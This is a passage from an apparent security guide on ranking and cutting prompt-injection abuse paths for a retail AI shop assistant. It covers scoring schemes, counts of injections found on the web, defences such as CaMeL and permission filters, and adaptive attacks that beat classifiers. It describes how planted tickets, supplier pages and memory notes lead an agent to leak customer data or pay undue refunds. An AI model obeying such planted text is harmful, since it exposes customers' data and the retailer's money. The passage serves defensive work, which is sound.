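Many teams prefer a standard scoring sheet. One of the older ones is DREAD, also from Microsoft, which rates a threat from 0 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds the ratings. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies DREAD to 57 threats to systems that use MCP, the common standard for connecting agents to tools. It classes a total of 25 or more as High and 40 or more as Critical. Four of the 57 threats fit links on the shop assistant's paths.

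| Threat | Score out of 50 | Link it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 50 (Critical) | B3, where the model follows the ticket |
| Data exfiltration | 25 (High) | B4, the email to an outsider |
| Insufficient access control | 25 (High) | D2, the search that ignores who may read |
| Context bleeding between users | 10 (Low) | C3, the memory that all sessions share |

Path B therefore gets at least two scores, and DREAD has no rule for combining them. If the reviewer takes the highest, every path that involves injection scores 50, so the scores no longer rank those paths.

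Adding ratings also conflicts with the chain rule, under which a path with one impossible link cannot succeed. Huang and colleagues rate insufficient access control at 0 for reproducibility, a score they define as "difficult or impossible", but its total is High because it scores 10 for damage and 10 for affected users. In the shop assistant, this fault would recur almost every time someone asked the right question, so its total would rise to at least 35. The damage scale is also a poor fit. It gives information disclosure 5 points and loss of availability 10, so emailing out customer data could count half as much as an outage.

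OWASP is developing a scheme specifically for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), and released version 0.8 in March 2026. It starts from CVSS, the software industry's usual severity score for a flaw, and raises it according to what the agent can do:

$$\text{AIVSS}=\left(C+(10-C)\times\frac{F}{10}\times T\right)\times M$$

*C* is the CVSS score, from 0 to 10. *F* is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and lasting memory, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak safeguards or none, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

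One of OWASP's worked examples resembles the start of path B. A disgruntled employee poisons the document store of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal data. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the factors add up to 7.5. The agent's abilities therefore add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, which brings the result to 8.9. The CVSS score is based on an attacker with high privileges. On path B, anyone with an email address can file a ticket, so the shop assistant would start from a higher CVSS score.

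The formula helps show where a risk comes from. In another example, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant, and the score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw, because most of the score comes from the agent's abilities.

AIVSS is less helpful for ranking. The CVSS scores of its ten worked examples span all four bands, from Low to Critical, but after the AIVSS adjustment seven are Critical and three are High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equal, so AIVSS doesn't rank the seven Critical examples against each other. Even the strongest safeguards can lower a score by only a third, a limit OWASP calls provisional. With those safeguards, the poisoned document store would score 5.9, slightly above its score of 5.8 before the adjustment. The formula also has no term for how many sessions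 a planted text reaches or how often attacks occur, so at best it measures severity. OWASP is developing a companion method that would use decision trees to turn the bands into decisions about what to fix.

### How far raters agree

A score is only useful if two careful people would give roughly the same one, and the evidence on this is thin. Huang and colleagues based some ratings on their own understanding of the threats and others on an existing list of MCP vulnerabilities. OWASP surveyed its contributors in December 2025 and found that, on average, they considered access control violations the most severe of its ten risks. The averages for the ten differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP takes this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but averages can also be close when experts disagree, because opposite rankings cancel out. The survey includes no figure for how often two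 people would score the same system similarly.

OWASP's own examples show how easily a score can change. The assistant whose goal shifts gets the full mark for self-modification because the attacker's conditioning changes its goal. The scoring guide reserves that mark for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. A reviewer who followed the guide more strictly might give 0.5 or 0, which would lower the result from 7.1 to 6.7 or 6.3 and the risk from High to Medium. Two reviewers who rate the paths separately before comparing notes will at least discover where they disagree.

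### How often attacks happen

The largest public count of planted instructions comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for almost 4,000 typical phrases and checked the matches, partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

Applying the rate of eight per million to the shop assistant would give a badly wrong estimate. If the assistant reads 10,000 supplier pages a year, the estimate would be one page with an injection about every 12 years. But the pages with injections belonged to only 285 of almost 25 million hosts, and the site's own operator had written about 80% of the injections, so a supplier is likely to have planted text on many pages or on none. Suppliers also differ from a random sample of the web, since they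 know the retailer and may have a reason to target it.

Few of the people who wrote the injections were after money or data. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, of which 13 were meant to steal data. Many of the rest were meant to make AI systems produce nonsense, to keep them from reusing the content or to reveal that a visitor was a bot. However, the few attempts at theft and at harmful commands were aimed mainly at customer-support agents, and the shop assistant is one. The injections also often last, as 66% of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

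Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections. The models obeyed the injections in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text and in 0.2% when they received the complete server response. However, in a quarter of the runs with the complete response, the model failed to produce a usable answer, often because the input was too long. Small models obeyed most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. None of the models had tools, so these rates can't be used to estimate the chance that the shop assistant pays a refund.

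The search looked for known phrases, mostly in English, so it would miss an instruction with unusual wording. It would also miss a site that shows planted text only to AI agents.

Google published the results of a similar search in April 2026. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a few crude attempts at theft or destruction, but little use of the more advanced techniques that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

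Reports of real attacks are still scattered. In August 2026 a practitioner writing in SC Media called the threat "still mostly theory" because the best-known examples were researchers' demonstrations. That same month, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. At least some attackers now use the technique, as in the Check Point case, where intruders silenced a company's log-reading agent.

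Incident databases add little about frequency. They don't count the systems or sessions in which nothing happened, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the incident records and practitioners' votes in OWASP's 2026 list agree closely on disclosure of sensitive information, the harm in paths B and D, but this agreement doesn't show how often it happens.

None of these sources covers support tickets or private chats. The web searches are relevant only to path C, and the incident records can't be used to estimate the likelihood of any of the four paths. The retailer's own logs are a better guide to paths A and D because they record every customer who argued for a refund outside the rules and every staff-only article that the search put in a customer's prompt. For path B, the reviewer can look for planted tickets in the index, but finding none is little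 evidence that nobody will plant one next month.

### The four paths in order

The ranking below sorts paths by their most realistic harm, then by likelihood where harms are similar. The path that the graph search added, in which a customer types a stranger's order number, belongs next to path B because it also leaks customer data and requires only a guess.

1. **Path B (a ticket causes customer data to leave by email).** It does the worst harm, since nobody can take the data back and one working ticket could expose many customers. The likelihood is very uncertain, but anyone can file a ticket and keep trying.
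2. **Path A (a customer talks the assistant into an undue refund).** Each loss is at most £200, but nothing limits the number of refunds. It is the likeliest of the three attacks because it takes no technical skill and the attacker receives the money directly.
3. **Path C (a supplier's page causes a refund in a later session).** It could cost as much as path A, and a single note reaches every customer. It ranks lower because the attacker needs control of a supplier's page and usually gains little from the refunds. A note that made the assistant email out customer data would do the same harm as path B and should rank beside it.
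4. **Path D (a customer sees a staff-only article).** This is the likeliest of all and may already have happened. It comes last only if the articles contain nothing worse than internal procedures, so the reviewer should read them before settling on this place. An article that explains the retailer's fraud checks would help people with path A, and one that contains passwords or customers' details would move path D to the top.

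## Choosing controls that cut the paths

Every link on an abuse path has a precondition, and a control cuts the link by making that precondition false. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary code enforces outside the model. Only this kind can cut a link reliably, because its result doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text, works only some of the time, so an attacker who keeps trying can still get through. Either kind can make the assistant less useful, so the reviewer should note that effect beside what the control stops.

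### Documents and search

Path B starts when the software indexes a ticket that anyone could have written. The simplest remedy is to stop indexing tickets and have staff turn the useful ones into help articles. This cuts B1 deterministically, but information about new problems takes longer to reach the assistant. A retailer that wants to keep tickets in the index can quarantine them, holding each one out of customers' searches until a member of staff approves it. Code enforces the hold deterministically, but approval depends on a reviewer, who can miss a planted instruction when tired and may pass a plausible false statement even when alert.

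The software should also store each passage's provenance, meaning who wrote it and how it arrived. Later checks depend on this record, and staff can use it after an attack to remove everything from one sender, though it blocks nothing by itself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk of injection through the documents of a furniture retailer's chatbot as low, because the documents are internal and the company could probably find out which employee had planted something. The shop assistant loses both protections when it indexes tickets.

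The main control on retrieval is to apply the reader's own permissions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun compare a search without them to an old website fault, in which anyone who changes the number in a web address can open someone else's record. The search code should take the customer's identity from the login and exclude passages that customer may not read before it picks the top K. If it picks the five best passages first and then removes the forbidden ones, the customer may be left with nothing. Telling the model not to quote staff articles is only a probabilistic control, because the model has already received the text.

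The permission filter is deterministic and cuts D2. It also cuts B2 if only the author and staff can read each ticket, but then the assistant can't use one customer's ticket to help another. The filter works only if the permissions in the index are current. If a manager restricts an article and the index keeps last month's public copy, path D stays open.

### The model's input

Several controls are meant to stop the model from following planted text, as it does in B3 and C4. Developers can put markers around untrusted text, repeat the user's request after each tool result, screen the text with a classifier, or train the model to ignore instructions in data. These controls are all probabilistic, so the model may still follow planted text when they are in place.

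*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested such controls on 60 shopping, coding and everyday tasks. In every task, the agent had to follow a helpful instruction it found along the way, such as a request to log in first. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

| Control | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63% | 31% |
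| Marking untrusted text | 55% | 28% |
| PromptGuard 2 (classifier) | 60% | 27% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10% | 2% |
| ProtectAI (classifier) | 0% | 1% |

The two strictest classifiers stopped the attacks largely by halting the tasks themselves, since they couldn't tell helpful instructions from harmful ones. PromptGuard 2 doesn't seem to reduce task completion when there is no attack. Under attack, completion fell to 21%, because the software discards a whole tool result when the classifier flags any of it. The shop assistant would be prone to the same problem, as its help articles consist mostly of instructions. Siu and colleagues attribute the problem to missing context. A request to delete a file may be an attack or what the user wants, and a classifier can't tell which from the wording alone.

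GPT-4o is old and the attack used one fixed template, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models. The benefit of marking untrusted text also varied by model. It cut the success rate from 12% to 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger relative drop than with GPT-4o.

Training the model to resist injection worked better in the same tests. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded. The original model completed 10% of tasks, and 12% of attacks succeeded. That 12% understates the original's vulnerability, because a model that fails at most of its own tasks will also fail at many of the attacker's. A retailer that rents its model has to rely on whatever training the provider has done.

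### Between the model and its tools

A successful injection can trigger any tool the model can call, and so can the model's own mistake, as Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* points out. Restricting the inputs each tool accepts limits the harm either can cause.

A tool's schema lists the details the model must fill in. The refund tool takes an order number and an amount. A narrower version would take only an item from the customer's own orders, and its code would work out the price and the card. The model could then no longer get the amount wrong, although staff would have to handle goodwill payments. The order lookup can take the customer's identity from the login in the same way. This cuts the route in which a customer types a stranger's order number. It also limits path B, since a planted ticket can then trigger lookups only of orders belonging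 to the customer in that session. However, the assistant then can't help people who shop without an account or ask about a relative's parcel.

The refund system should check the refund rules itself, using the order record, which shows when the customer bought the kettle, what they paid, whether they have already been refunded and whether the kettle has come back. This check cuts A2 but can leave C4 open. To cut C4 as well, the website can show the order and amount in a box that the model can't write to, and the refund system can wait for the logged-in owner to press a button.

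That button relies on human approval, which is partly probabilistic. Code can guarantee that nobody gets a refund without a click, but not that the person has read what they are approving. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters. *APPA* (2026) also lists approval fatigue as a drawback of mandatory approvals. It also matters who approves. The order's owner is a good judge of whether they asked for a refund, as in path C, but a customer attempting path A will approve their own. A member of staff therefore needs to approve exceptions to the refund rules.

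General-purpose agents need broader checks than a refund tool does. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares every tool call with lists of allowed and forbidden commands, files and network addresses. It blocks any call that includes a forbidden item and asks the user about anything on neither list. On three sets of attacks hidden in outside content, five models resisted at least 93% of attacks without ClawGuard and all of them with it. On attacks hidden in packaged skills, average resistance rose from 57% to only 87%. ClawGuard enforces its lists deterministically, but it derives some rules automatically from the user's request and uses a language model to judge whether skills are safe, so the rules and the safety judgements can both be wrong. It also assumes that the user who confirms the rules before work starts is honest, so using it on a public website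 would let path A's attacker help to write the rules.

### Exits and memory

The email code can refuse to send to any address except the one on file for the logged-in customer. This deterministic check cuts B4 and breaks the loop in which the assistant emails a planted ticket back to the support address, but it also prevents customers from having receipts sent to their accountants. The chat window needs its own rule, because data can leave in the address of an image. It should load no outside images and link only to the retailer's own site. These restrictions work only if no permitted address passes data on, which was not the case in EchoLeak.

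Two deterministic controls can cut the paths that run through memory. The memory tool can block all saves once a session has read an outside page (C2), or the software can load each customer's notes only into that customer's own sessions (C3). With C2, the assistant loses useful facts about products. With C3, it can't apply what it learns from one customer to the rest. A milder option is to save only fixed fields that cannot hold an instruction, such as a preferred language chosen from a list.

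Expiry limits the damage but does not cut the link. A note that lasts a week reaches only that week's customers, but the assistant can store it again the next time it reads the supplier's page. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) recommends limiting the scope and lifetime of memory to prevent leaks between tasks, but reports no measurements of how well this works.

### Designs that separate untrusted text from decisions

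Even with these controls, a single model still reads all the input and decides every action. Some designs change this so that text from outside can't determine the assistant's actions.

Suppose a logged-in customer writes, "Email me the supplier's advice on descaling my kettle." In plan-then-execute, the model sees only this request and writes a fixed list of tool calls: read the supplier's page, then email the customer. The software runs only the calls on that list, so an instruction on the page to pay a refund has no effect. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) adds that software can check the whole plan against security rules before anything runs. But the email's text still comes from the page, so an attacker can decide what it says. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that steps that look harmless can do harm together. For example, a plan that may only find and move files can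 still move secret ones to a public drive.

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. The privileged model reads the request and can call tools, but never sees outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software called an orchestrator passes material between them:

1. The privileged model asks for the supplier's page. The orchestrator fetches it, stores it under the name PAGE and gives the model only that name.
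2. The privileged model asks for the descaling advice in PAGE. The quarantined model reads the page and writes an answer, which the orchestrator stores as ADVICE.
3. The privileged model calls the email tool with ADVICE as the message. The orchestrator inserts the real text just before sending.

The planted instruction can corrupt the advice, but it never reaches a model that can issue a refund. Alternatively, the quarantined model can return only a yes or no, which the privileged model can safely read.

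Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, combines the two ideas and adds a check on data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that its privileged model writes the plan as a program in Python. For the kettle, a simplified version might be:

```
page   = read_page(kettle_supplier)
advice = quarantined_model("Find the descaling advice", page)
send_email(to=customer_address, body=advice)
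```

An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. These records spread like the labels on the diagram, so the advice carries the page's record. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the call and these records against a policy. A policy can, for example, forbid emailing anything derived from private data to someone who isn't entitled to read it. The interpreter would then block a program from sending Ana's order history to an address found on the supplier's page.

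The policy matters because fixing the program in advance doesn't control the data that flows through it. Suppose the program pays a refund if the supplier's page lists the kettle as recalled. A supplier can trigger the refund by announcing a false recall, without giving the model any instruction. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and used fake cookie notices inside adverts to send the agent to an attacker's site. Policies were of little use there because a mouse click has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to. Girrens and Wang note that even for ordinary tools, the protection is only as good as each tool's policy.

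CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A planted instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its written request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and keeping the records attached. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with it on each agent and none with the separate channels.

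For the shop assistant, the most serious limitation is that all three designs trust the user's request. They would stop a ticket or supplier's page from adding a refund to the plan, but the attacker in path A writes the request that the plan is based on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest two other patterns for their furniture retailer, though neither replaces the check in the refund system. In one, the model can only choose from a fixed menu of safe actions, which means turning away requests that nobody foresaw. In the other, the software turns the customer's message into a database query and then deletes the message from the prompt, so the message can't influence how the model presents the result.

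### Cost and adoption of these designs

The measured cost of CaMeL ranges from moderate to total, depending mainly on whether the model can plan the task in advance.

| Test | Task success without CaMeL | Effect of CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues: 112 professional tasks, five models | Varied by model | 21.6 points lower on average, and 13.4 points lower for the two strongest models |
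| Foerster and colleagues: computer tasks | Varied by model | Kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models |
| Li and colleagues: 60 open-ended tasks, four models | 10% to 60% | 0% for every model |

The zero partly reflects Li and colleagues' choice of tasks, all of which required the agent to change its plan after reading something. CaMeL's fixed program can't do this. By their count, only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most widely used test, require it, so AgentDojo results probably understate how much CaMeL hurts performance on open-ended work. Most requests to the shop assistant, such as finding a parcel or returning a kettle, are predictable and would be affected less. A request to follow the steps in a help article until the kettle works would be much harder to plan in advance.

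The first two tests also left out the policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing arbitrarily among many possible policies, and Foerster and colleagues considered policies hard to apply to screens. Their figures therefore include the losses from separating the models but not those from blocking legitimate calls that break a policy. CaMeL also requires developers to document the exact format that every tool returns, because its program must handle a tool's output before the privileged model has seen any.

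CaMeL also took much longer than prompts or filters in *ToolFence* (2026), because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that those controlling execution could triple the cost of running an agent. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

Researchers are trying to make the separation less rigid. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the model that reads outside text may call tools, but labels on what it has read limit which calls it can make. *APPA* addresses label explosion, which can leave an agent unable to act. When a check fails, *APPA* searches for permitted steps that would make the call acceptable instead of abandoning the task.

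Adoption was still at an early stage in 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES, the labelling system from Costa and colleagues, was available in the company's Agent Framework for developers. FIDES plans one step at a time while hiding restricted results from the planner, so it can adjust more easily than CaMeL. The announcement doesn't state how many products use it. Microsoft says most agents rely on a defensive system prompt or a home-made list of allowed actions. Sophos' undated article *Inside the lethal trifecta* found no production-grade version of CaMeL and no such design in mainstream coding agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot agent.

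A retailer building an ordinary shop assistant therefore has little reason to start with CaMeL. The narrow tools and back-end checks are older techniques that don't require the model to plan differently. Separation becomes more attractive when an agent must combine many tools in ways its developers can't list in advance, though those are also the tasks where separation currently has the greatest drawbacks.

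### Why stacked filters fail together

A team that can't cut a link may stack several probabilistic controls on it. As with the links of a path, the team can multiply the failure rates of two filters only if it measures the second rate on attacks that passed the first filter. Suppose each filter alone stops 95% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of attacks get through both. If they look for similar signs, an attack that passes one is more likely to pass the other. If half of the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second, 2.5% get through, ten times as many as with independent filters. In the worst case, the second filter catches nothing that the first missed, and 5% get through.

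These rates are also averages over the testers' texts, and an attacker who finds one ticket that passes both filters can keep filing it.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found a shared weakness of this kind. They adapted attacks to each of ten defences and grouped the results by how open-ended the user's request was. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to do whatever an outside text said, such as everything on an online to-do list. On these tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against three filters. Two were small classifiers and the third was a language model that removes suspicious text, but all three looked for text that reads like an injected instruction. An attacker could avoid them by writing the harmful step as an ordinary list item. Ma and colleagues tested the filters one at a time, so these figures don't give the success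 rate against several filters used together. The figures do suggest that a second filter would help least on the tasks where the first is weakest.

Three designs that restrict the agent's actions did not share the weakness, and attacks on them succeeded at most 11% of the time on every kind of task. One of these, Progent, limits which tools an agent may use for a given task and reduced task success by at most seven points. The loss was larger on Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks, where GPT-4o completed only 7% with Progent in place.

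A second layer therefore helps most when it fails for a different reason from the first. Unusual wording may get past a classifier, but it doesn't affect the rule about email recipients. Deterministic controls can also fail together. The permission filter, the order lookup and the recipient rule all take the customer's identity from the login, so someone who steals a customer's password gets past all three for that customer.

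### A small set for the shop assistant

The reviewer now has more possible controls than the retailer can afford, and needs the cheapest set that cuts every serious path. If *K(p)* is the set of deterministic controls that would cut path *p*, and *c(k)* is the cost of control *k* in money and lost usefulness, the task is to choose a set *S* that satisfies

$$\min_S\sum_{k\in S}c(k)\quad\text{so that}\quad S\cap K(p)\neq\varnothing\ \text{for every serious path }p$$

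Each path needs at least one chosen control that cuts it. With a dozen paths, a reviewer can choose the controls by hand. The reviewer lists the controls that would cut each path, first chooses the control for any path that has only one, and then looks for controls that cut several paths.

The refund check cuts paths A and C, and the permission filter cuts B and D. However, the filter may not keep B closed, because the retailer wants old tickets to help other customers. If it removes personal details from the tickets and opens them to everyone, D stays closed but B reopens. Instructions on a supplier's page could cause the same leak by email without going through the ticket search. The recipient rule covers both cases, so it belongs in the set. A fourth control deals with the stranger's order number, a threat ranked alongside path B.

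| Control | Cuts | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The refund system checks the order record and waits for the owner's click | A, C | The record contains the facts that the rules depend on, nothing else can pay refunds, and owners read before clicking |
| Email goes only to the logged-in customer's address on file | B | An attacker can't change that address |
| The search returns only what the customer may read | D | Permissions in the index are correct and current |
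| The order lookup covers only the logged-in customer's orders | The stranger's order number | The attacker can't log in as someone else |

The recipient rule only stops data from leaving by email, so the ban on outside images and links is needed too. Order records don't show whether a kettle arrived broken, so a customer who lies about it will pass the refund check unless the retailer requires the kettle back first. This is ordinary refund fraud, which existed before AI assistants, and a limit on refunds per customer will cap the loss.

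Other harms remain even if every assumption holds. A planted ticket can still make the assistant give false advice about returns, and a supplier's note can still make it praise that supplier's kettles in every later session. The recipient rule also doesn't protect a customer who is the target, because planted text could make the assistant use the retailer's real address to email that customer a link to a fake payment page. Fixed email templates would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer write personal replies. No comparable rule exists for false answers, because ordinary code can't check whether free text is true. The retailer can have staff review the articles customers see most often, and can put the official returns policy on a page the model doesn't write.

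## Testing a control on the path it is meant to protect

Each of the four controls the retailer has chosen depends on an assumption that could be false. A developer can quickly show that the email code rejects a stranger's address, but that test would pass even if an old receipts script could also send email, which would leave path B open. Before relying on a test, the reviewer has to know how much of the path it covered.

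### One component, one link or the whole path

The table shows three levels of test for path B. The third needs a sealed copy of the live system, which runs the same code, model and settings but contains invented customer records and has no connection to anything real.

| Level | Test on path B | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Call the email code directly with a stranger's address | The rule rejects that address | Whether all email goes through this code |
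| Link | Put the ticket in a customer's prompt and watch what the model does | How often the model follows this ticket once it is there | Whether the ticket would ever get there |
| Whole path | Email the ticket to the sealed copy, let the real indexing, search and tools run, and ask about a broken kettle | The path is open, if data leaves | Whether another ticket would have worked, if no data leaves |

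A link test measures one factor in the chain of probabilities used for ranking. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) defines an exact form of this test, called a threat snapshot. The tester records everything the model would receive at one moment in a task, inserts the attack, calls the model once and scores the output from 0 to 1, without having to build the rest of the agent. The team, which included two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, compared 34 models on 30 snapshots, using attacks drawn from 194,331 that people had written for a hacking game. Models that reasoned more before answering were more secure, but larger models were not.

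Bazinska and colleagues suggest testing a longer attack as a chain of snapshots, since a model keeps nothing between calls except the text it receives. Each snapshot must then contain what the earlier steps would really have produced. If a tester writes the memory note for path C by hand and makes it blunter than any note the model would save, the result would be weak evidence of how the shop assistant would handle the real attack.

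Whole-path tests avoid this problem but are harder to interpret when an attempt fails. If 100 tickets fail because the search never retrieved them, the model has not been tested. The tester should log how far each attempt got.

Planting the ticket directly in the prompt makes sense when the test is about a link after retrieval. With the illustrative figures for path B, the search picks the ticket in 30% of sessions, so 100 whole-path runs test the model only about 30 times. Planting the ticket gives 100 tests and also covers the case of an attacker who has become very good at getting tickets retrieved. The ticket has to be retrieved by the search itself when the control under test acts before the prompt, as quarantine and the permission filter do, or when the result will be used as the likelihood of the whole path. Both kinds of test should use the same ticket wording, since the search terms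 in Chang and colleagues' emails may also have influenced the model.

Testing path D requires no planted content. The tester logs in as a customer, asks ordinary questions whose best answers are in staff-only articles, and checks whether any of those articles reach the prompt.

### What to count

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so its value depends on how the tester defines the goal. On path B, the model may try to send the email and the recipient rule may block it. In that case the attack succeeds against the model but fails against the system, and the tester should record both results.

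If an attacker can try repeatedly, testers also need to measure success within *k* attempts, the share of test scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts works. Calculating this from the single-attempt rate usually gives the wrong answer. In 2025 the security firm Gray Swan measured attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%.

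One likely reason is that scenarios differ. If *pₛ* is the chance that one attempt works in scenario *s*, and there are *N* scenarios, then

$$\text{success within }k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\left[1-(1-p_s)^k\right]$$

If an attack has a 10% chance of success per attempt in one scenario and no chance in another, 100 attempts at each will almost always succeed in the first and never in the second, so the overall success rate is about 50%. Calculating from the average per-attempt rate of 5% would wrongly suggest near-certain success, so the tester has to run the *k* attempts.

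Dehghantanha and Homayoun define several measures that a team can calculate from the logs. The Unsafe Action Rate is the share of scenarios in which the system takes an action that breaks its policy:

$$\text{UAR}=\frac{\text{scenarios with a violation}}{\text{all scenarios}}$$

The overall violation rate covers ordinary requests as well as attacks, so it can include violations on path D, which the attack success rate misses. But it also depends on the mix of requests. If 100 attacks produce 20 violations, the rate is 20%. Adding 900 harmless requests lowers it to 2% with no change to the system. It is better to report separate rates for attacks and ordinary requests.

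The Retrieval Risk Score rates the passages in a prompt. Each passage gets a risk *rᵢ*, based on signs such as an unknown author or wording that gives orders, and a weight *αᵢ* for how much the answer relied on it:

$$\text{RRS}=\sum_i\alpha_i r_i,\qquad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

Suppose an answer relies 70% on a help article with a risk of 0.1 and 30% on a ticket with a risk of 0.8. The weighted average is 0.07 + 0.24, or 0.31. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that a high score should trigger human approval or restrict the tools. An average is a doubtful trigger, because harmless articles lower the score even when the answer also relies on a dangerous ticket. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest citations as one way to set the weights, but this would have given the EchoLeak email a weight of zero, because its author told Copilot not to mention it. The highest risk of any single source in the prompt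 seems a safer trigger.

Time-to-Contain is the time from the start of an incident until an operator or an automatic switch stops it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend regular drills with harmless incidents, and reporting the slowest cases along with the median. The team must first decide what counts as the start. A planted ticket may sit in the index for a month before its first leak, and counting from the leak leaves out that month. If 40 customers a day ask about broken kettles and containment takes three days, a ticket that works every time affects 120 customers. Turning off the email tool stops the leak, but the incident isn't over until someone removes the ticket.

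Each of these figures should appear beside the rate of task success without an attack, which is the share of ordinary requests the system completes. Otherwise a classifier like ProtectAI, which left the agent in *AgentDyn* unable to finish any task, can look effective.

### Attackers who adapt

Most published figures for injection defences come from fixed attack sets, which are lists of malicious texts written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who knew there was a defence and worked to beat it. Ten were designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden content out of a model. The defences included special prompts, extra training, classifiers, and checks that depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

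Automated attackers proposed a text, saw how the defended system responded and revised the text over many rounds. More than 500 people also attacked a selection of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. The automated attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences, marking untrusted text and repeating the user's request, had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%.

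The two classifiers that looked strictest in *AgentDyn* also failed to stop most attacks, although PIGuard was somewhat more resistant than the other classifiers. Attacks got past ProtectAI more than 90% of the time and PIGuard 71% of the time, compared with 1% and 2% for *AgentDyn*'s single template. The tasks and models differed, but not enough to explain the gap.

On a subset of scenarios that both attacked, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. The competitors also beat all 40 challenges in the competition. A team that runs one automated attack tool and finds nothing therefore has little evidence that its control works.

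These are worst-case figures, because the attackers had plenty of computing power, could watch the defended system respond and, against the classifiers, could see the confidence score. Someone who emails a ticket to the retailer sees neither the responses nor the score, though they can practise on a copy if they know which model and classifier the retailer uses. The rates are evidence that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but they don't measure what share of real tickets would. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different tests for different ones. All 12 defences were probabilistic, so the results don't apply to a rule about email recipients.

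*Agentic AI Security*, a 2025 survey by Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, also cites earlier adaptive attacks that succeeded half the time against eight defences. For the retailer, this means telling testers exactly how a filter works, showing them what it blocks and giving them time to get round it. If they fail, the filter has withstood those testers, but Nasr and colleagues say that no such test can prove a defence robust.

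### What AgentDojo and similar benchmarks cover

AgentDojo measures whether an agent can finish office tasks in areas such as email, Slack, travel and banking, and whether instructions hidden in a tool's result can divert it. This covers links B3 and C4, where the model either follows planted text or doesn't. AgentDojo puts the planted text straight into the tool's result, so it doesn't test retrieval. Each run is a single session with an honest user, so the benchmark doesn't cover stored notes or path A. Its built-in attacks are fixed, although researchers can add their own, as Nasr and colleagues did.

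The tasks are also unusually easy for defences that discard outside text, since few of them require the agent to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues described this gap in common agent benchmarks and built AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of task that require the agent to act on outside text.

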